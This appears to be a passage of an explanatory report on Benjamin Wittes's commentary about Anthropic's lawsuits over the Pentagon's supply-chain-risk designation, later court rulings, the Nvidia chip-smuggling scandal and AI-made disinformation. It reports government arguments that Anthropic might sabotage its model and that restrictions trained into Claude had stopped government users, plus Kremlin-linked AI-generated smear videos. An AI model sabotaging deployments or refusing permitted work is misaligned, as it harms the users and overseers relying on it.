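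Judge Rita Lin tested the limits of the government's theory with a hypothetical in which the government ended the defense contracts of anyone who had ever criticized the president, on the ground that such people couldn't be trusted. She asked Harlow whether the more lenient First Amendment test for government employees and contractors would still apply. Harlow said it would, but that the outcome would depend on the facts. The exchange lends some support to Wittes's analogy, because a rule that treats criticism as grounds for distrust could reach many contractors besides Anthropic.

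### Predictions and rulings

Rozenshtein predicted on March 2 that Anthropic would sue, quickly get a court order and eventually win. He thought the White House might then lose interest, partly because of a report that day that it was dropping its appeals in the law firm cases. But on March 13, panelist Eric Columbus told Wittes and colleagues that the administration had already reversed course on those appeals.

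Anthropic had by then filed two suits, one in California over section 3252 and one in the D.C. Circuit over the 2018 act. Lin skipped the usual temporary restraining order and scheduled a hearing on a preliminary injunction for March 24. Wittes took her eagerness as a good sign for Anthropic but said the company was presumably losing business while it waited. Kate Klonick, a law professor and Lawfare senior editor, thought the good sign might be worth the wait.

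At the hearing, Lin said the government's conduct looked like "an attempt to cripple Anthropic," according to Axios' *Judge says government's case got "worse" in Anthropic fight*. Wittes led the debrief that evening, but his fullest written reaction came in his column after the injunction. He called a quick appeal "all but certain," thought the case would probably go to the Supreme Court on an emergency basis, and predicted that the government would lose there too.

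There was no quick appeal, which Wittes later said had surprised him. In her final ruling on August 27, Lin wrote that the government had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model," as quoted in ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She also found that the government wanted to make an example of the company, which is close to what Wittes had argued in March.

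Wittes, Bower and colleagues (2026) discussed the decision the next day in *The Trials of the Trump Administration, August 28*. Wittes said that a model, once shipped, is "a bunch of coefficients on a bunch of variables" that the company can change only by sending updates. He also said that Glasswing, a program Anthropic had started in April to help protect critical software from cyberattack, was "not the behavior of a cybersecurity threat."

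Wittes and Klonick disagreed about whether the government would appeal. Klonick doubted it would, because it had conceded so much and the facts were so embarrassing. Wittes thought the government might not need good facts. Its theory, as he described it, is that invoking national security at the Supreme Court wins "four votes just by showing up." Lin had also held that Hegseth's post on X was a final agency action, which means that courts can review it. Klonick wondered whether officials would now post more carefully. Wittes gave that "no chance," saying that the APA can't regulate impulse control.

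On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted much of the argument Wittes had dismissed in March. The majority held that the Pentagon had ample grounds to doubt that Claude would "perform as needed and intended," because Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, those restrictions had stopped government users before, and a dispute had arisen over a current military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the act's definition of a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein had filed a brief supporting the company.

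The majority also rejected the free speech claim central to Wittes's comparison. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI. Wittes himself had first described the dispute as being about contract rights. The ruling doesn't refute his whole argument, though, because the court was reviewing only the narrower measure, an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. His analogy fits Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott much better, and those measures were at issue in the case before Lin. Still, his prediction that the government would lose everywhere was too confident.

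On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

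Rozenshtein had also suggested the two sides might "kiss and make up" because Claude was so useful. That has happened only in part. According to FedScoop's *Record 'has gotten worse for the government' in Anthropic dispute, judge says*, Harlow said at the July hearing that the Pentagon would finish phasing out Anthropic's products by September 30. But the government was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and Lin said expanding such use would be inconsistent with the Pentagon's claims in court.

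Congress may settle the issue for future companies. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*, a spectator's account of the July hearing, a pending defense bill would bar the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

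## What has Wittes said about chip exports, intelligence and AI-made disinformation?

Wittes has discussed all three subjects on Lawfare's shows, but Lawfare's notes and descriptions for those episodes don't attribute an opinion to him. He was one of four panelists on chip exports, and their answers are only in the audio. In the older episodes on intelligence and disinformation, he mainly asked other people for their views.

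### Chip exports

The main discussion was on the November 2026 panel "Nightmare on Pennsylvania Avenue," where Wittes, Scott Anderson, Roger Parloff and Julia Curlee talked about a scandal at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. According to Lawfare, American intelligence had reportedly concluded that she worked for China's Ministry of State Security. Megaspeed was already under scrutiny for allegedly funneling Nvidia chips to China in violation of American export controls.

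Those controls date from the Biden administration. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts that officials designed them to hold back Chinese chipmaking and AI because they saw America's lead in AI as critical to national security. The drawback was that Washington would have to force allies to comply and might hurt the sales of American companies, including Nvidia.

The Trump administration loosened the rules in December 2025. The Commerce Department now decides case by case whether to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and a rival chip from AMD, according to *Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Some analysts worry that making H200s for China will take up manufacturing capacity that Nvidia would otherwise use for equal or better chips for American customers. That would reduce the United States' computing power while increasing China's.

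The Megaspeed case is about smuggling, so it doesn't show whether licensed sales are a mistake. Someone could favor selling H200s openly and still want the government to prosecute a company that diverts chips. But the scandal is also relevant to licensing policy, because Jensen Huang was pressing the administration to loosen the rules. President Trump had reportedly received a warning about the relationship before he invited Huang on a trip to Beijing in May.

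Lawfare's notes for the panel include a broad question about what this means for Nvidia, export control policy and the AI industry, but they don't record whether Wittes or any of his colleagues wants tighter or looser controls.

The Chinese government called the spying allegations "purely unsubstantiated," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*. Megaspeed said it takes its duty to comply with American export law "extremely seriously," according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

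Whatever Wittes said on the panel probably came before Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, since Lawfare's notes describe Huang as still in charge. Huang resigned after an internal investigation, as Revell, Kazin and Betz reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (2026). A week later, a panel without Wittes discussed a dispute in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was blaming Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for failing to blacklist Megaspeed despite months of warnings, according to Lawfare's *The “Alfred Hitchcock’s The Bird Dogs” Edition*. The Commerce and Justice Departments had also taken the unusual step of publicly describing their criminal investigation of the company.

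According to The Long Game Podcast in *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* (2026), Nvidia then rehired Huang at the president's request, and he testified before the Senate on December 3. In *Congress Roasts Jensen Huang* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of Huang, describes senators of both parties as furious with Huang. Mowshowitz notes that Senator Jim Banks objected to Huang's lobbying on the GAIN Act, a proposal to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. The proposal addresses the worry about scarce manufacturing capacity that CSIS describes.

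### Intelligence

Wittes's two interviews on AI, intelligence and governance are now mostly of historical interest. He spoke to Jim Baker in 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and to John Allen and Darrell West in 2020.

Baker, the former FBI general counsel, treated AI as a counterintelligence problem, meaning one of detecting and stopping foreign spies. He said the United States had to protect its AI from theft and that an adversary could use AI against the country. The Megaspeed allegations resemble his worry about theft, except that China was allegedly after the chips that run AI.

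Allen and West, both senior to Wittes at Brookings, discussed their book on governing AI. The interviews show that Wittes regarded AI as a national security subject long before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Disinformation

In April 2023 Lawfare released a live panel on AI and cybersecurity that Wittes held with Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook; Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter for The New York Times; and Dave Willner, who then ran trust and safety at OpenAI.

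One argument from the panel was that a single person with a language model could now do the work of a building full of propagandists. Russia had such a building in St. Petersburg, where employees of the Internet Research Agency ran fake American social media accounts around the 2016 election. The argument is strongest on cost, since a model can write endless posts in fluent English, but weaker on influence, since a propagandist still needs accounts that look real and people who read and believe the posts. Crediting the argument to Wittes or any other speaker would require checking the recording.

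Wittes also interviewed ChatGPT for the podcast, partly about hateful and false content, and had the researcher Eve Gaumond fact-check its answers. This was sensible because a chatbot can describe its own safeguards fluently and still get them wrong, so finding out whether it will produce hateful material requires testing it.

In October 2026, researchers attributed two AI-generated videos to Storm-1516, a Kremlin-linked influence operation, according to Lawfare's notes for a panel that didn't include Wittes. The videos falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual abuse. The case doesn't really test the argument from 2023, because targeting one candidate with two videos is a different tactic from flooding social media with cheaply produced text.
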